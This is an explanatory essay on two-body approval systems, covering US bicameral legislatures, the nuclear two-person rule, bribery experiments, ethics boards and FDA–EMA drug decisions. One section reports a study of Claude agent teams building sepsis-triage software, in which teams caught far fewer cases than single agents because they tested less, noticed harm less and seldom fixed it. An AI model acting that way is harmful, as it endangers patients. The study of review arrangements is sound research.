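The reliance effect was the weak point in James Wilson's case for two similar chambers. Brown and Garlick, in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, looked for it in 186,453 bills from 44 US states between 2009 and 2018. On average, the second chamber passed 73 per cent of the bills it received from the first. It passed a smaller share where the legislature had more resources. The pass rate was about 11 percentage points lower in states with sessions one standard deviation longer than average than in states with sessions one standard deviation shorter than average. Measures that combined time, pay and staff gave similar results, but pay and staff spending had no clear effect when the researchers separated them from session length. The ideological distance between the chambers mattered surprisingly little.

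In Utah, where legislators are short of time, the two chambers in effect divide the work of review, and each relies on the other to do its share. Legislators have no personal staff and pass about 462 bills in 33 working days, or 14 a day. The typical successful bill gets about 4.2 minutes of floor time in its first chamber and 2.2 minutes in the second, excluding voting. Senate rules require two floor votes at least a day apart, but senators skipped one of them for 58 per cent of the House bills that passed, compared with 33 per cent of their own.

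Pass rates can fall for reasons other than closer scrutiny. In Massachusetts, which the statistical analysis leaves out, the Senate president held up a horse-racing bill in 2018 to retaliate against the speaker of the House. Also, no one judged whether the bills that failed deserved to fail. The Utah timings are better evidence of effort, but they come from only one state. Brown and Garlick suggest that states either give both chambers the means to examine bills or consider having one well-resourced chamber.

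### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as files and code, and researchers can give the same job to one agent or to nine. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) with five of Anthropic's Claude models. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

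Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With the three most capable models, the teams' software caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software written by a single agent. With the other two models, the gap was about 5 points or less. The model with the largest gap on the sepsis task had the smallest gap when the task was to write a program that recommended news articles, so a developer cannot safely predict the gap on one task from the gap on another.

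In several versions of the experiment, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before the coder could mark it as finished, which is close to a second approval. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also told some reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though the results varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

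The transcripts suggest why. Teams tested the finished sepsis software on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. For the news program, they consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts knowing how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

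The agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks, which is often what a user wants and was not necessarily laziness. A reviewer who approves parts one at a time can miss a danger that appears only when the parts run together.

### What makes a check a deterrent

Suppose one proposal in ten is unsafe, and a careful examination catches 80 per cent of unsafe proposals while a careless one catches none. A careful lone body prevents 8 failures per 100 proposals. If a careful second body follows, the first body's care prevents only 1.6, because the second would have caught the other 6.4. A first body that worries only about failures therefore has a fifth as much reason to be careful as it would alone.

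The other 6.4 faults matter to the first body again if it has to answer for faults that the second one finds. If the penalty for each is the same as for a failure, the first body has exactly as much reason to take care as it had alone. It will take more care than that only if the penalty is higher for a fault the second body finds than for a failure, or if failures often go unnoticed. If investigators trace only one failure in ten back to the body that approved it, a careless body working alone has to answer for only 0.8 extra faults per 100 proposals, compared with about 6.6 when a careful checker reviews its work.

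Checks worked better on surgeons and auditors than on nurses, perhaps because they exposed faults in surgery and auditing that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A patient seldom learns that an operation was unnecessary, and a false pollution reading could go unnoticed for years. But when one nurse quietly corrects another's dose, the nurse who made the error may face no consequence.

The penalty also has to fall on somebody in particular. If two bodies sign the same form, each can blame the other when something goes wrong, so it helps to record who examined which part and what they found. The AI experiments suggest that the responsible party also needs a view of the whole and the power to act on it. The first body has nothing to fear from the second if the second lacks the time to find faults or if the two collude.

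A body that is short of time can still deter unsafe approvals by examining a random sample thoroughly, as the engineers in Gujarat did. If the threat of a re-check cut the first body's unsafe approvals by 80 per cent, from 20 to 4, the result would match that of two independent bodies that both examine everything, and the second body would examine only about 163 proposals instead of 830. But the 80 per cent reduction in Gujarat came from the whole package of reforms, so re-checks that put nobody's income or licence at risk would probably achieve less.

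## When the two bodies have different interests

A second body can be worth having even if it knows nothing the first doesn't. The first body may knowingly approve a bad proposal because it gains from the proposal, has been bribed, or is one person acting alone. The second body can then stop the proposal by refusing it, without having to discover anything new.

### Two people for every nuclear weapon

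The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the plainest example. According to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. If one person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, the unit must report a violation, even if that person did nothing wrong. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes an additional physical barrier in missile silos, where the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

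Suppose one person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon if they could. If commanders pair people at random, both members will be willing in only one pair in a million. But under the formula for correlated decisions, a correlation of just 0.01 between partners raises this to about 11 in a million, and a saboteur who can choose or recruit a partner raises it much further.

Several rules for two-person teams make collusion or a useless partner less likely. Both members must have passed a reliability programme, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and neither can a guard at the entrance and a technician inside. People who store and account for tamper-evident seals cannot install them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also keeps people off these teams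 if they have access to secret information about how someone might set off a weapon without authority. Such a person could presumably do more damage before a partner reacted.

The rule requires two people at the bottom of the chain of command, where the danger is a rogue insider, but it does not protect against a mistaken order from the top. The President is the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department defines unauthorised use as use that the President or the proper chain of command has not approved. If the President orders a launch because of a false alarm, two officers who turn their keys together have followed the rule. The rule also does not prevent honest errors that both people make, as when crews at Minot loaded live warheads without noticing.

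### Two chambers in place of a larger majority

A legislature has to worry about a group that uses its majority to take from everyone else, but usually not about a lone saboteur. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Bicameral Legislature* illustrates this with nine voters, three each from Labor, Property and Trade. Each interest elects one member of the House, while each of the three Senate constituencies contains one voter from each interest. A bill needs two votes out of three in each house.

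Labor and Property can combine in the House to pass a law at Trade's expense. It will pass the Senate only if two senators also owe their seats to Labor and Property voters. If one of the two senators they need was elected with a Trade vote, Labor and Property have to offer Trade something too. The second house can therefore make no difference or come close to requiring everyone's consent, depending on how the winning coalitions in the two houses overlap.

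A quarter of the voters can control one house by trading votes, but a minority needs 7/16 to control a second house with unrelated districts as well, because it is easier to assemble two separate majorities that overlap only by chance. In principle, the same quarter could control both houses if they all lived in the right places, but each of them would then be very hard to replace and could hold out for a larger share of the gains.

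A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority rule to impose the same requirement, because half the voters in seven eighths of the districts make up 7/16 of the electorate. That rule would also obstruct ordinary bills that most people mildly favour. Two chambers barely affect such bills, since a majority of a large electorate will usually have a majority in both houses. Buchanan and Tullock considered this selective effect the great merit of a second chamber, but they assumed thoroughly mixed constituencies, which no country has. Grofman and colleagues quote Buchanan and Tullock's remark that American farmers had a "built-in coalition" in both houses of Congress, and a second house offers little protection against such a group.

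Two other accounts concern what the chambers do once they disagree. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1992 that having two chambers helps a legislature find the policy that would beat every other in a majority vote, if there is one, and discourages it from repeatedly replacing one policy with another if there is not. As evidence, he compared American policy with that of Britain, where one chamber in effect decides. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000), in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, call such evidence suggestive at best, because countries with two chambers may be stable for other reasons.

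Tsebelis and Money's *Bicameralism* (1997) separates changes that make both chambers better off from changes that help one at the other's expense. Wikisum's *Tsebelis and Money*, student notes on the book, calls these the efficient and political dimensions. If a farm subsidy wastes half its money on paperwork, both chambers gain from cutting the paperwork, whichever farmers they represent. They then have to divide the savings, and each extra dollar for one chamber's farmers comes from the other's. Requiring both chambers to approve a change ensures that neither ends up worse off by its own reckoning, but it doesn't protect people whom neither chamber represents.

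### Forty groups in a laboratory

Bottom and colleagues tested the effect on stability in an experiment that changed only the chambers and kept everyone's preferences the same. Forty groups of six students each had to choose a point on a map. Each student had a favourite point and earned more money the closer the group's choice was to it. If the group couldn't agree, it stayed at a fixed starting point. The students could discuss anything except how much they stood to earn and deals to share the money afterwards.

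Ten groups sat as a single chamber, where any four votes could move the point. The other thirty sat as two chambers of three, and a move needed two votes in each. In ten of these groups, players 4 and 5, whose favourite points were close together, shared a chamber and could block any move. In another ten, players 2 and 3 shared a chamber and could do the same. Both divisions created a core, a set of points that no coalition with enough votes would agree to leave. In the last ten, the researchers split up the allies so that no core existed.

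In the two arrangements with a core, 15 of the 20 groups ended in the region the theory predicted. Choices in these arrangements were also much less scattered. Along the map's horizontal axis, which separated the two predictions, the standard deviation was about 17 points when players 4 and 5 were the blocking pair and 13 when players 2 and 3 were. It was nearly 30 with two chambers and no core, and 40 with one chamber. One group with two chambers and no core passed six motions in a row, cycling twice through the same three coalitions.

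A second chamber therefore brought stability only when it separated people with different interests, as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected. But the average earnings show that the stable outcome was far from neutral.

| | Players 4 and 5 can block | Players 2 and 3 can block |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | $1.86 | $9.17 |
| Player 3 | $0.88 | $4.14 |
| Player 4 | $10.81 | $1.42 |
| Player 5 | $8.95 | $1.91 |

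Player 4 earned more than seven times as much with a veto as without one, although the player's preferences and arguments were the same. Appeals to fairness seldom helped. In one group, players 4 and 5, who had no veto, pleaded until the others returned to a less lopsided point, and then earned more than the pair with a veto. This happened in no other group.

The students all sat in one room, so the experiment tested the voting rule and not the effect of separate debates. It also had no right answer, only outcomes that benefited different people, so it shows that a well-designed second chamber makes policy harder to change but not that it makes policy better.

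### Are two harder to corrupt than one?

Madison thought that a senate would double the people's security by requiring two bodies to agree to any scheme where "the ambition or corruption of one would otherwise be sufficient". If a briber has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each body, and the chances are independent, the briber has only a 1 per cent chance of corrupting both.

However, that applies only to a briber who wants an approval. A briber who wants to stop a proposal needs to corrupt only one of the two bodies, and the chance of corrupting at least one is 19 per cent. Requiring both bodies to approve therefore makes an approval harder to buy but a rejection easier. In a model by Diermeier and Myerson, which Testa summarises, approval is also harder to buy with two chambers, because a lobby that wants a new law has to pay each of them enough to keep it from blocking the bill.

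Facchini and Testa (2009), in *Reforming Legislatures*, argue that a second approval body may even reduce the bribe needed to win approval. In their model, a legislature orders a public project from a firm, which offers the legislator a share of the profit in return for an inflated price. Voters want the low price, but they can only respond by voting out a legislator who agrees to the high one. A legislator can serve two terms. In the second, he can't be reelected, so he takes the bribe. In the first, he takes it only if it makes up for what he loses by being voted out.

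Suppose the inflated price gives the firm a profit of 100. Agreeing to it costs the legislator 10 as a taxpayer, and seeing a rival pursue other policies is as bad for him as losing 20. He also gives up the bribe he would have taken in the second term. If he is a strong bargainer and could have got 80 of the 100, his price in the first term is 10 + 20 + 80, or 110, which is more than the firm can pay. If he could have got only 20, his price is 50, which the firm can afford. The voters' protection in the first term therefore depends on how large a bribe their legislator hopes to get in the second.

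A second chamber can weaken that bargaining position if time is short. The chambers deal with the bill in turn, and if the deadline allows only one round of talks with each, a chamber that rejects the firm's offer has no time to make a counteroffer, and no project goes ahead. The firm can therefore offer little and expect both chambers to accept. Facchini and Testa think this helps explain why American state budgets often pass at the last minute with spending for well-connected groups attached, since missing the deadline can shut down the state government.

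With enough time, two chambers can do better than one, depending on how they divide power. The best arrangement in the model gives both chambers equal decision powers but restricts their right to amend. The worst gives the second chamber an unrestricted right to amend, which tends to preserve the status quo. A second chamber that can only accept or reject, the usual form of a joint approval rule, falls in between.

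Nebraska's experience fits the model's reversal of the common view. It is the only US state to have given up its second chamber, and when it did so in the 1930s, critics feared a "lobbyist's paradise". Facchini and Testa report that later rankings placed it among the least corrupt states. One state is weak evidence, since Nebraska may have had honest politics for other reasons.

Testa (2010), in *Bicameralism and corruption*, compared 35 democracies between 1996 and 2004. Legislators were more accountable with two chambers when one party controlled both and the parties were far apart politically, but less accountable when different parties controlled them. This is nearly the reverse of what Sieyès expected in 1795, when he feared that a party in control of both houses would remove the safeguard. Divided control may reduce accountability because voters cannot punish one party for a bad deal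 without rewarding the rival that also agreed to it. But countries with divided chambers differ from the rest in many ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

### When pairs are no more honest

Companies and public agencies often require two signatures on a contract or payment, a rule managers call the four-eyes principle. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, a 2011 discussion paper, Jan Schickora had people play a standard bribery game and found more corruption when two people decided together than when one decided alone.

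The psychologists Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found something similar in a 2015 article, *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player heard the report, then rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise, they received nothing. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The actual pairs reported matches nearly five times as often as that, and about 50% more often than people who rolled both dice themselves.

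Neither player could get the money without the other, as under a joint approval rule. But both gained from the lie, so the second had no reason to object, and helping a partner may even have made lying feel more acceptable. Two officials who will share a bribe also both gain from wrongdoing, as do a company's managers and a board under the same commercial pressure, whereas a saboteur's partner at a missile base has nothing to gain from an explosion. The auditors in Gujarat were also a second check, and they reported false readings while the plants they checked chose and paid them.

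These experiments suggest that the number of signatures matters less than whether the second signatory would lose something by going along with the first. They involve small sums and strangers whose careers are not at stake, so they do not show that a second signature is useless where detection is likely and the penalty is severe.

### Who gains when nothing changes

Giving the second body an opposing interest solves that problem but creates another, because a body that can block bad proposals can also block good ones that would harm its interests. Bottom and colleagues cite the political scientist Barry Weingast's argument that the US Senate, by representing states, gave slave owners a veto over laws that threatened them. In his account, the Civil War came when new free states undermined that veto. As its defenders promised, the second chamber was stable and protected a minority from the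 majority, but it also helped to keep millions of people, who had no vote in either house, enslaved.

The effect of a veto depends on who is harmed by leaving things as they are. The same veto rule favours people who live near the site when it applies to new pollution permits, and the factory when it applies to new pollution limits.

An opponent of the US Constitution who wrote as Centinel doubted that any arrangement of institutions could make selfish politicians behave, and thought that only voters could. In a passage that Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism* quotes, he warned that with several bodies "the people will be perplexed and divided in their sentiments" about who was to blame. Some would accuse the senate and others the house, and both might escape. With a single chamber, voters who suffered from a bad law would know whom to remove. The article adds that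 citizens may watch their politicians less closely if they think a second chamber is doing it for them, which would be a reliance effect among voters.

Centinel's objection seems stronger for refusals than for approvals. If both bodies approve a bad proposal, voters can blame both. But members of the first chamber can take credit for passing a popular bill while counting on the second to kill it. Publishing each body's votes separately helps if the second body has to vote, but it can often refuse a bill by doing nothing, as the Senate has done with House bills.

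Some evidence suggests that voters do lose influence. Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig, in *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, compared surveys of voters' left–right positions with the generosity of sick pay, unemployment insurance and pensions in 15 democracies, mostly between 1978 and 2010. In countries with one chamber or a weak second one, benefits became more generous over the years after the typical voter moved left. In countries with a strong second chamber, such a shift had almost no effect.

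The effect of a second chamber seems to depend on whether it has as much power as the first. Among countries with two chambers, policy followed public opinion where the lower house dominated, but not where the houses had equal powers, as in Italy and Switzerland. Choosing the two houses' members by different methods made no clear difference. Immigration policy showed a similar pattern, and in Belgium policy followed opinion more closely after a reform weakened the senate in the 1990s.

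Only five countries in the study had chambers of equal power, one of them for only part of the period, so something else they share could explain the result. Ezrow and colleagues controlled for several alternatives, including federalism and electoral rules, and the result held. It is harder to say whether the result counts against the second chamber. Madison wanted a senate that would resist passing moods, and a senate that did this well would also weaken the link between opinion and policy. But the link was missing over the long term as well as from year to year, and a change of opinion that lasts for years is hard to regard as a passing mood.

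### Telling a fault from an interest

If the second body refuses a proposal to protect its own interests, it has a strong incentive to claim that it found a fault. In the running example, about one in six of the proposals that the second body refuses is unsafe. Suppose that, to protect its own interests, it also refuses half of the proposals in which it finds no fault. It then refuses about 446 safe proposals and 18 unsafe ones, so only about one in 26 of the refused proposals is unsafe.

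About one in 180 of the proposals that the interested body approves is unsafe, the same as for a neutral body. If the body's interest has nothing to do with safety, outsiders can therefore trust its approvals as much as a neutral body's, but they should infer much less from its rejections.

A second body with different interests can add more information if it has to name a fault precisely enough for someone else to look for it. An engineer with no stake in a dam can check the claim that its spillway cannot carry a flood of a certain size, but not the claim that the project is premature. The check works even when the second body's motive is bad. A rival firm may search a design for weaknesses purely to delay it, but an independent engineer can still confirm any real fault it finds, and the rival may search harder than a friendly reviewer would.

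What ends a refusal also helps show the reason for it. A reviewer who objects to a fault should withdraw the objection once the proposer has repaired it. If the reviewer finds a new objection each time, or gives way in return for something unrelated, the fault was probably not the real reason. The Massachusetts Senate president who held up a horse-racing bill to retaliate against the speaker would presumably have released it unchanged in return for a concession on another matter.

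A single refusal may remain ambiguous, but a series is easier to interpret. If a reviewer rejects one supplier's proposals for a weakness it accepts in another's, the weakness cannot explain the difference. Organisers can test whether the supplier's identity affects decisions by sending the reviewer matched cases with the supplier's name removed, or by asking it to write down its standards before it knows whose proposal is coming.

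An approval body can be justified in rejecting a proposal that has no faults. A state's senators, for example, may vote against a well-drafted law because it would hurt their state, which is what voters elected them to do. Such a vote isn't evidence that the law is badly drafted. But a body appointed to look for faults shouldn't use its veto to bargain.

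## What the delay costs, what it buys, and who wins a disagreement

A second body that never bargains still takes time, and the sound proposals have to wait along with the unsound ones. The net value of its review is the harm it avoids by stopping unsafe proposals, minus the benefits lost when it stops safe ones, minus the cost of waiting for every proposal the first body sends on:

net value = (unsafe proposals stopped × harm of a wrongful approval) − (safe proposals stopped × cost of a wrongful refusal) − (proposals sent on × cost of waiting)

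In the running example, if a wrongful approval is a loss of 10 and a wrongful refusal is a loss of 1, an independent second body reduces total losses by 79, before counting the delay. It reviews the 830 proposals sent on to it, so it breaks even if the delay causes a loss of about 0.095 per proposal. If the two bodies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is about 40 and the break-even loss is about 0.048 per proposal.

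These figures are easier to judge as lengths of time. Suppose a product is useful now but will be obsolete in five years, so each month of delay loses a sixtieth of its benefit. The independent second body can then take nearly six months before its review does more harm than good, and the correlated one nearly three. If the product will be obsolete in a year, the limits are about five weeks and two and a half weeks. Delay does less harm when it postpones the benefits without shortening them, as with a bridge.

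The formula treats a refusal as final, which it often isn't. If proposers can return with better evidence, so that a wrongful refusal causes only half as much loss on average, the break-even loss from waiting rises to about 0.14.

The wait also depends on whether the second review has to follow the first. If both bodies start at once, the second adds delay only when it is slower, but it then has to examine all 1,000 proposals. *Operation Trialblazer* (HHS, 2026), the US health department's plan to speed up early drug trials, criticizes some ethics boards for not starting to review a trial until its application to the drug regulator has taken effect. In an emergency there may be no time for even a quick second review, which is why, according to Vermeule, a ship has only one captain.

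### Many ethics boards, one trial

In the United States, most medical research on people needs approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board. When a trial without federal funding runs at many hospitals, each hospital's board may review the same plan, so these trials are a good place to study what the extra reviews add.

*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies through 35 boards. The boards at the coordinating hospitals, which went first, asked for 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other. Later submissions needed at most ten changes each. On the first study, 11 of 19 boards asked for nothing, and on each study two boards accepted an earlier board's decision. About a third of the 65 changes to consent forms concerned readability, grammar or usage. But two boards on each study also wanted to amend the research plan, where one would expect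 a serious fault to appear. We can't tell from a count of changes whether those boards had found one.

In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 13 boards independently reviewed a standard plan for a study at 14 hospitals, and none required a revision. We would expect this result if the boards were useless or if the plan had no faults. A better test would be to send boards a plan with planted faults, as Song did with code and writing.

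Local review can also make consent forms inconsistent. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) found that boards reviewing the same plan approved different practices, and that their consent forms differed in how fully they covered the basic elements of informed consent. The forms' reading levels ranged from US eighth grade to beyond high school.

A local board is also limited as a safeguard because its refusal stops the trial only at its own hospital. If the trial is dangerous, patients elsewhere remain at risk unless the board tells the other boards what it found.

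The delay is easier to see than the benefit. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* covered nine large heart trials, in which a typical hospital took 255 days to get started. Hospitals using a central board got approval faster than those using a local one. The comparison was not randomised, and the more recent trials, which used central boards more often, also differed in other ways.

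The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has required a single review board for most of its multi-site studies since January 2018, and rules for other federally funded research followed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, proposed a similar rule in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). The FDA was still considering one in 2026, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS says duplicate reviews add work "without any corresponding benefit to research participants", but gives no figures to support this. Its plan is meant to win early trials back from countries such as China.

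Single review has saved less work than its supporters hoped. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of invited specialists from 47 organisations. Most hospitals that had handed a study over to another board still reviewed it internally because they remained responsible for the patients, and some in effect repeated the whole review. For low-risk studies, which a hospital's own board can usually approve within two weeks, coordinating with an outside board could take more work than it saved. A 2026 opinion piece, *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, argues that the single-review requirement has failed to remove the delays. Neither source measured the time saved or lost.

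Some of the hospitals' checks can add information, because an outside board may not know that state law forbids part of a study or that the plan's "standard" treatment is unusual in that region. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* lists legal compliance and feasibility among the possible goals of local review. A narrower second review could cover just those points and leave the rest of the plan to the first board.

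### Two regulators, the same medicines

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judge many of the same medicines for separate markets. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (2019), Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. Paquet reports that the first decisions agreed in 91 per cent of cases, rising to 98 per cent after resubmissions and re-examinations. In the two remaining disagreements, only the EMA approved the drugs, which were corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease.

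Two independent agencies will agree most of the time if most cases are easy, so frequent agreement does not show that one of them is redundant. Suppose 950 of 1,000 medicines are good, and each agency approves 97 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad. If their errors are independent, they agree on 93 per cent of the medicines, yet the second agency would stop 8 of the 10 bad ones that the first approves. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 96 per cent and the second would stop only 4. If the second copies the first, they agree on everything and the second stops none. So a small difference in the rate of agreement can go with a large difference in the value of the second review.

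The rate also leaves out medicines that only one agency saw. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) covers 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. A third had no European authorisation by the end of that period, but the EMA had refused only nine. After allowing for withdrawals and late approvals, the researchers concluded that companies had never applied to the EMA for about 200, perhaps because they expected too little profit. Some may also have expected a refusal. If a second body deters weak applications, it will seem to agree with the first more than it does.

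Disagreement is more common when the evidence is thin. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined 21 uses of cancer drugs that at least one of the agencies had approved through a special route for medicines with limited data. The EMA did not approve four and the FDA did not approve one, so the agencies disagreed on nearly a quarter. The share is probably lower for borderline drugs in general, because the sample excluded any that both agencies had turned down.

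Regulators sometimes read the same data differently. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) describes a sickle cell drug that the FDA approved because patients in a trial had fewer hospital visits for painful crises. The EMA's committee considered that the main study had not shown this effect. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports five cases in which the Canadian regulator and the EMA had the same information. In two of them, the EMA approved a medicine that the company had withdrawn in Canada.

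The EMA credits the high rate of agreement to growing cooperation with the FDA since 2003. The agencies have joint working groups and can advise a company together while it develops a medicine, but each evaluates the application separately. Cooperation could have raised the rate of agreement by correcting mistakes at both agencies or by giving them the same blind spots. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how patients fared on the medicines that one agency approved and the other stopped.

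A second regulator that agrees with the first does not necessarily work faster. *FDA first to global follow-on* found that five Australian cancer drug reviews that fully matched the FDA's took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the others. The sample is small, but it suggests that agreement saves time only if the second regulator relies on the first one's work, which makes it less independent.

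### What time does by itself

Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA saw additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. Brennan quotes the comparison's finding that when the FDA approved a medicine at the second attempt, it usually relied on data that the EMA had received during its first review. Many of the early disagreements therefore arose because the agencies decided at different times, and a single agency that waited for the data might have reached the same result.

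It is easy to credit the second body with benefits that come from waiting. Suppose, as an invented case, that new evidence during the wait exposes 6 of the 20 unsafe proposals in the running example, and the first body withdraws them. That avoids harm worth 60 without a second body. An independent second body then stops about 11 of the remaining 14 unsafe proposals, along with 81 safe ones, for a further net gain of about 31. Anyone who compared results before and after the second body was added would credit it with 91, about three times its real contribution. It would still be worth adding if it cost less than 31 and didn't lengthen the wait.

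A waiting period helps when the first body errs because it decided too quickly or lacked data that will soon arrive. It does little to correct a blind spot, or the bias of a body that will still profit from approval three months later. It also does little when the missing evidence can come only from use. In that case, a small trial release would provide more information than a three-month wait.

The traditional worry about elected assemblies is that they act in haste. John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, called the country's appointed Senate a place of "sober second-thought". Vermeule asks why anyone should consult an impulsive chamber when a sober one is available. His best answer is that the impulsive chamber may supply energy and ideas that the sober one lacks. Some creative teams similarly hold a "yes" meeting, where nobody may criticise, and then a "no" meeting to criticise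 the proposals. This works only if the sober chamber goes second, but the US Constitution lets most bills start in either chamber, so the House can act impulsively on a bill that the Senate has already considered soberly.

Requiring the same assembly to vote twice creates a delay with fewer resources than a second body needs. A person's second guess helps more after a delay, but in the experiments Vermeule cites, guesses from two people did better still. An assembly may also vote to skip the delay when tempers are high, unless the constitution forbids it.

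Requiring a second approval can delay only part of a decision's effect. Under Vermeule's plan for the US Supreme Court, a first ruling would bind the parties at once but become precedent only after a second ruling. His example is a 1942 case in which the Court, under wartime pressure, allowed a military tribunal to try enemy combatants captured in the United States. The plan would not have helped those defendants, but it would have let the Court decide later, under less pressure, whether the ruling should apply to anyone else. Similarly, a first approval could release a product to a few customers straight away while a second body decides on general sale.

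### Two chambers and a crowded calendar

*The Impact of Bicameralism on Legislative Production* (Rogers 2003) argues that adding a second chamber need not reduce the number of laws, because a second chamber can usually propose laws as well as reject them. People on both sides of the argument about second chambers usually assume that the number falls. Suppose a single chamber passes 100 bills a year, and a new second chamber proposes 100 more. If each chamber passes 73 per cent of the other's bills, the average that Brown and Garlick found for second chambers in US states, 146 become law. The total falls below 100 only if each chamber rejects more than half of the other's bills.

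Rogers also looked at the four US states that have changed their number of chambers. He calls this evidence "very rudimentary" but thinks that, together with the theory, it casts serious doubt on the usual claim. His argument does not apply to a body that can only accept or refuse proposals, since it adds none of its own.

A crowded calendar can also change who benefits from a second chamber. In the bribery model described earlier, a shortage of time weakened a legislator's bargaining position. Facchini and Testa (2016), in *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, calculate how high the risk of a bill running out of time must be for two chambers to be cheaper to bribe than one. In an invented example, a single chamber would demand 85 of a firm's profit of 100 to pass an overpriced project. A second chamber that can only accept or reject would demand another 5, so with plenty of time the firm would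 pay 90.

But the first chamber also wants the credit for building something. If turning the firm down brings a 40 per cent risk that the session will end with no project at all, the first chamber's price falls to 70, and the firm pays 75 for both. With these values, two chambers cost the firm less than one whenever the risk is above about 13 per cent. This is a model's result, and it depends on legislators disliking a session that ends without a project. Facchini and Testa illustrate it with New York's 2005 budget. The press reported at the time that the governor might have to accept hundreds of millions of dollars in extra spending to get the budget passed by the deadline.

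A deadline therefore favours whoever minds least what happens when it passes, and that depends on the default rule.

### Who wins when the bodies disagree

When two approval bodies disagree, the institution still has to do something, so it needs a default rule. Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, imagined a sick man in the same position, who could not "lie down, and die between them" when his two physicians gave opposite advice. The choice of rule largely determines which mistakes the institution makes.

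The table applies four default rules to the running example. The last column compares each rule with a single body, again counting a wrongful approval as 10 and a wrongful refusal as 1, and leaves out any harm from waiting.

| Default rule | Safe proposals approved, of 900 | Unsafe proposals approved, of 100 | Gain over one body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, second body examines everything | 729 | 4 | 79 |
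| Refusal, second body examines only half in time | about 365 | 2 | about −265 |
| Approval after a deadline, second body examines only half in time | about 770 | 12 | about 40 |
| A third body settles disagreements | about 802 | about 7 | about 120 |
| The second body can only delay | about 802 | 12 | about 72 |

A proposal is usually refused unless both bodies approve it. This rule makes wrongful refusals more likely, and it lets the second body block a proposal by doing nothing, as the US Senate does with many House bills. If that body is short of staff, its backlog becomes hundreds of refusals that nobody decided on.

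If proposals are approved automatically after a deadline, the same backlog leads to wrongful approvals. The FDA uses this default for early drug trials. HHS says these can go ahead 30 days after the agency receives the application, although the agency can put a trial on hold. An overworked second body can limit the damage by examining the riskiest proposals first. But a proposer may try to use up the review time by answering questions slowly, so it helps if the reviewer can pause the deadline while it waits for an answer, as the EMA does.

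A third body does best in the table because it brings new evidence to the 97 disputed proposals and delays only those. If it is as accurate as the other two and independent of them, it approves about 73 of the 81 safe proposals that the second body refused and about 3 of the 16 unsafe ones. Refusing all 97 is better only if a wrongful approval is more than about 23 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A real arbiter may be less neutral. If it tends to side with the first body, it will approve more unsafe proposals, much as the London screening arbitrators overruled the AI's correct alarms.

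The British House of Lords can only delay most bills. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the House of Commons can pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about a year, if it passes them again in the next session. For bills that deal only with taxes and public spending, the delay is one month. The Commons therefore wins any disagreement it cares enough to continue, and the rule errs towards approving bills that should be rejected. In the last year of a parliament, though, the Lords' objection can amount to a full veto, because the Commons may have no next session in which to try again.

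The table's figures for a delaying veto assume that the first body drops half of the unsafe proposals to which the second body objects, and a tenth of the safe ones. If the first body never changes its mind, the veto only adds delay. The Lords keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which makes sense because such a bill would postpone the election at which voters could punish the Commons for passing it.

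If a decision is easy to reverse, the second approval can come after the decision takes effect. Under a sunset clause, for example, a law starts at once and lapses unless the legislature renews it. The benefits aren't delayed, but an unsafe law does harm until the second vote.

Vermeule points out that even choosing a default has a drawback, because people argue about which one applies. American lawyers still dispute when a president may act without the consent of Congress. Advisory review avoids this problem, but it leaves the second body without a veto.

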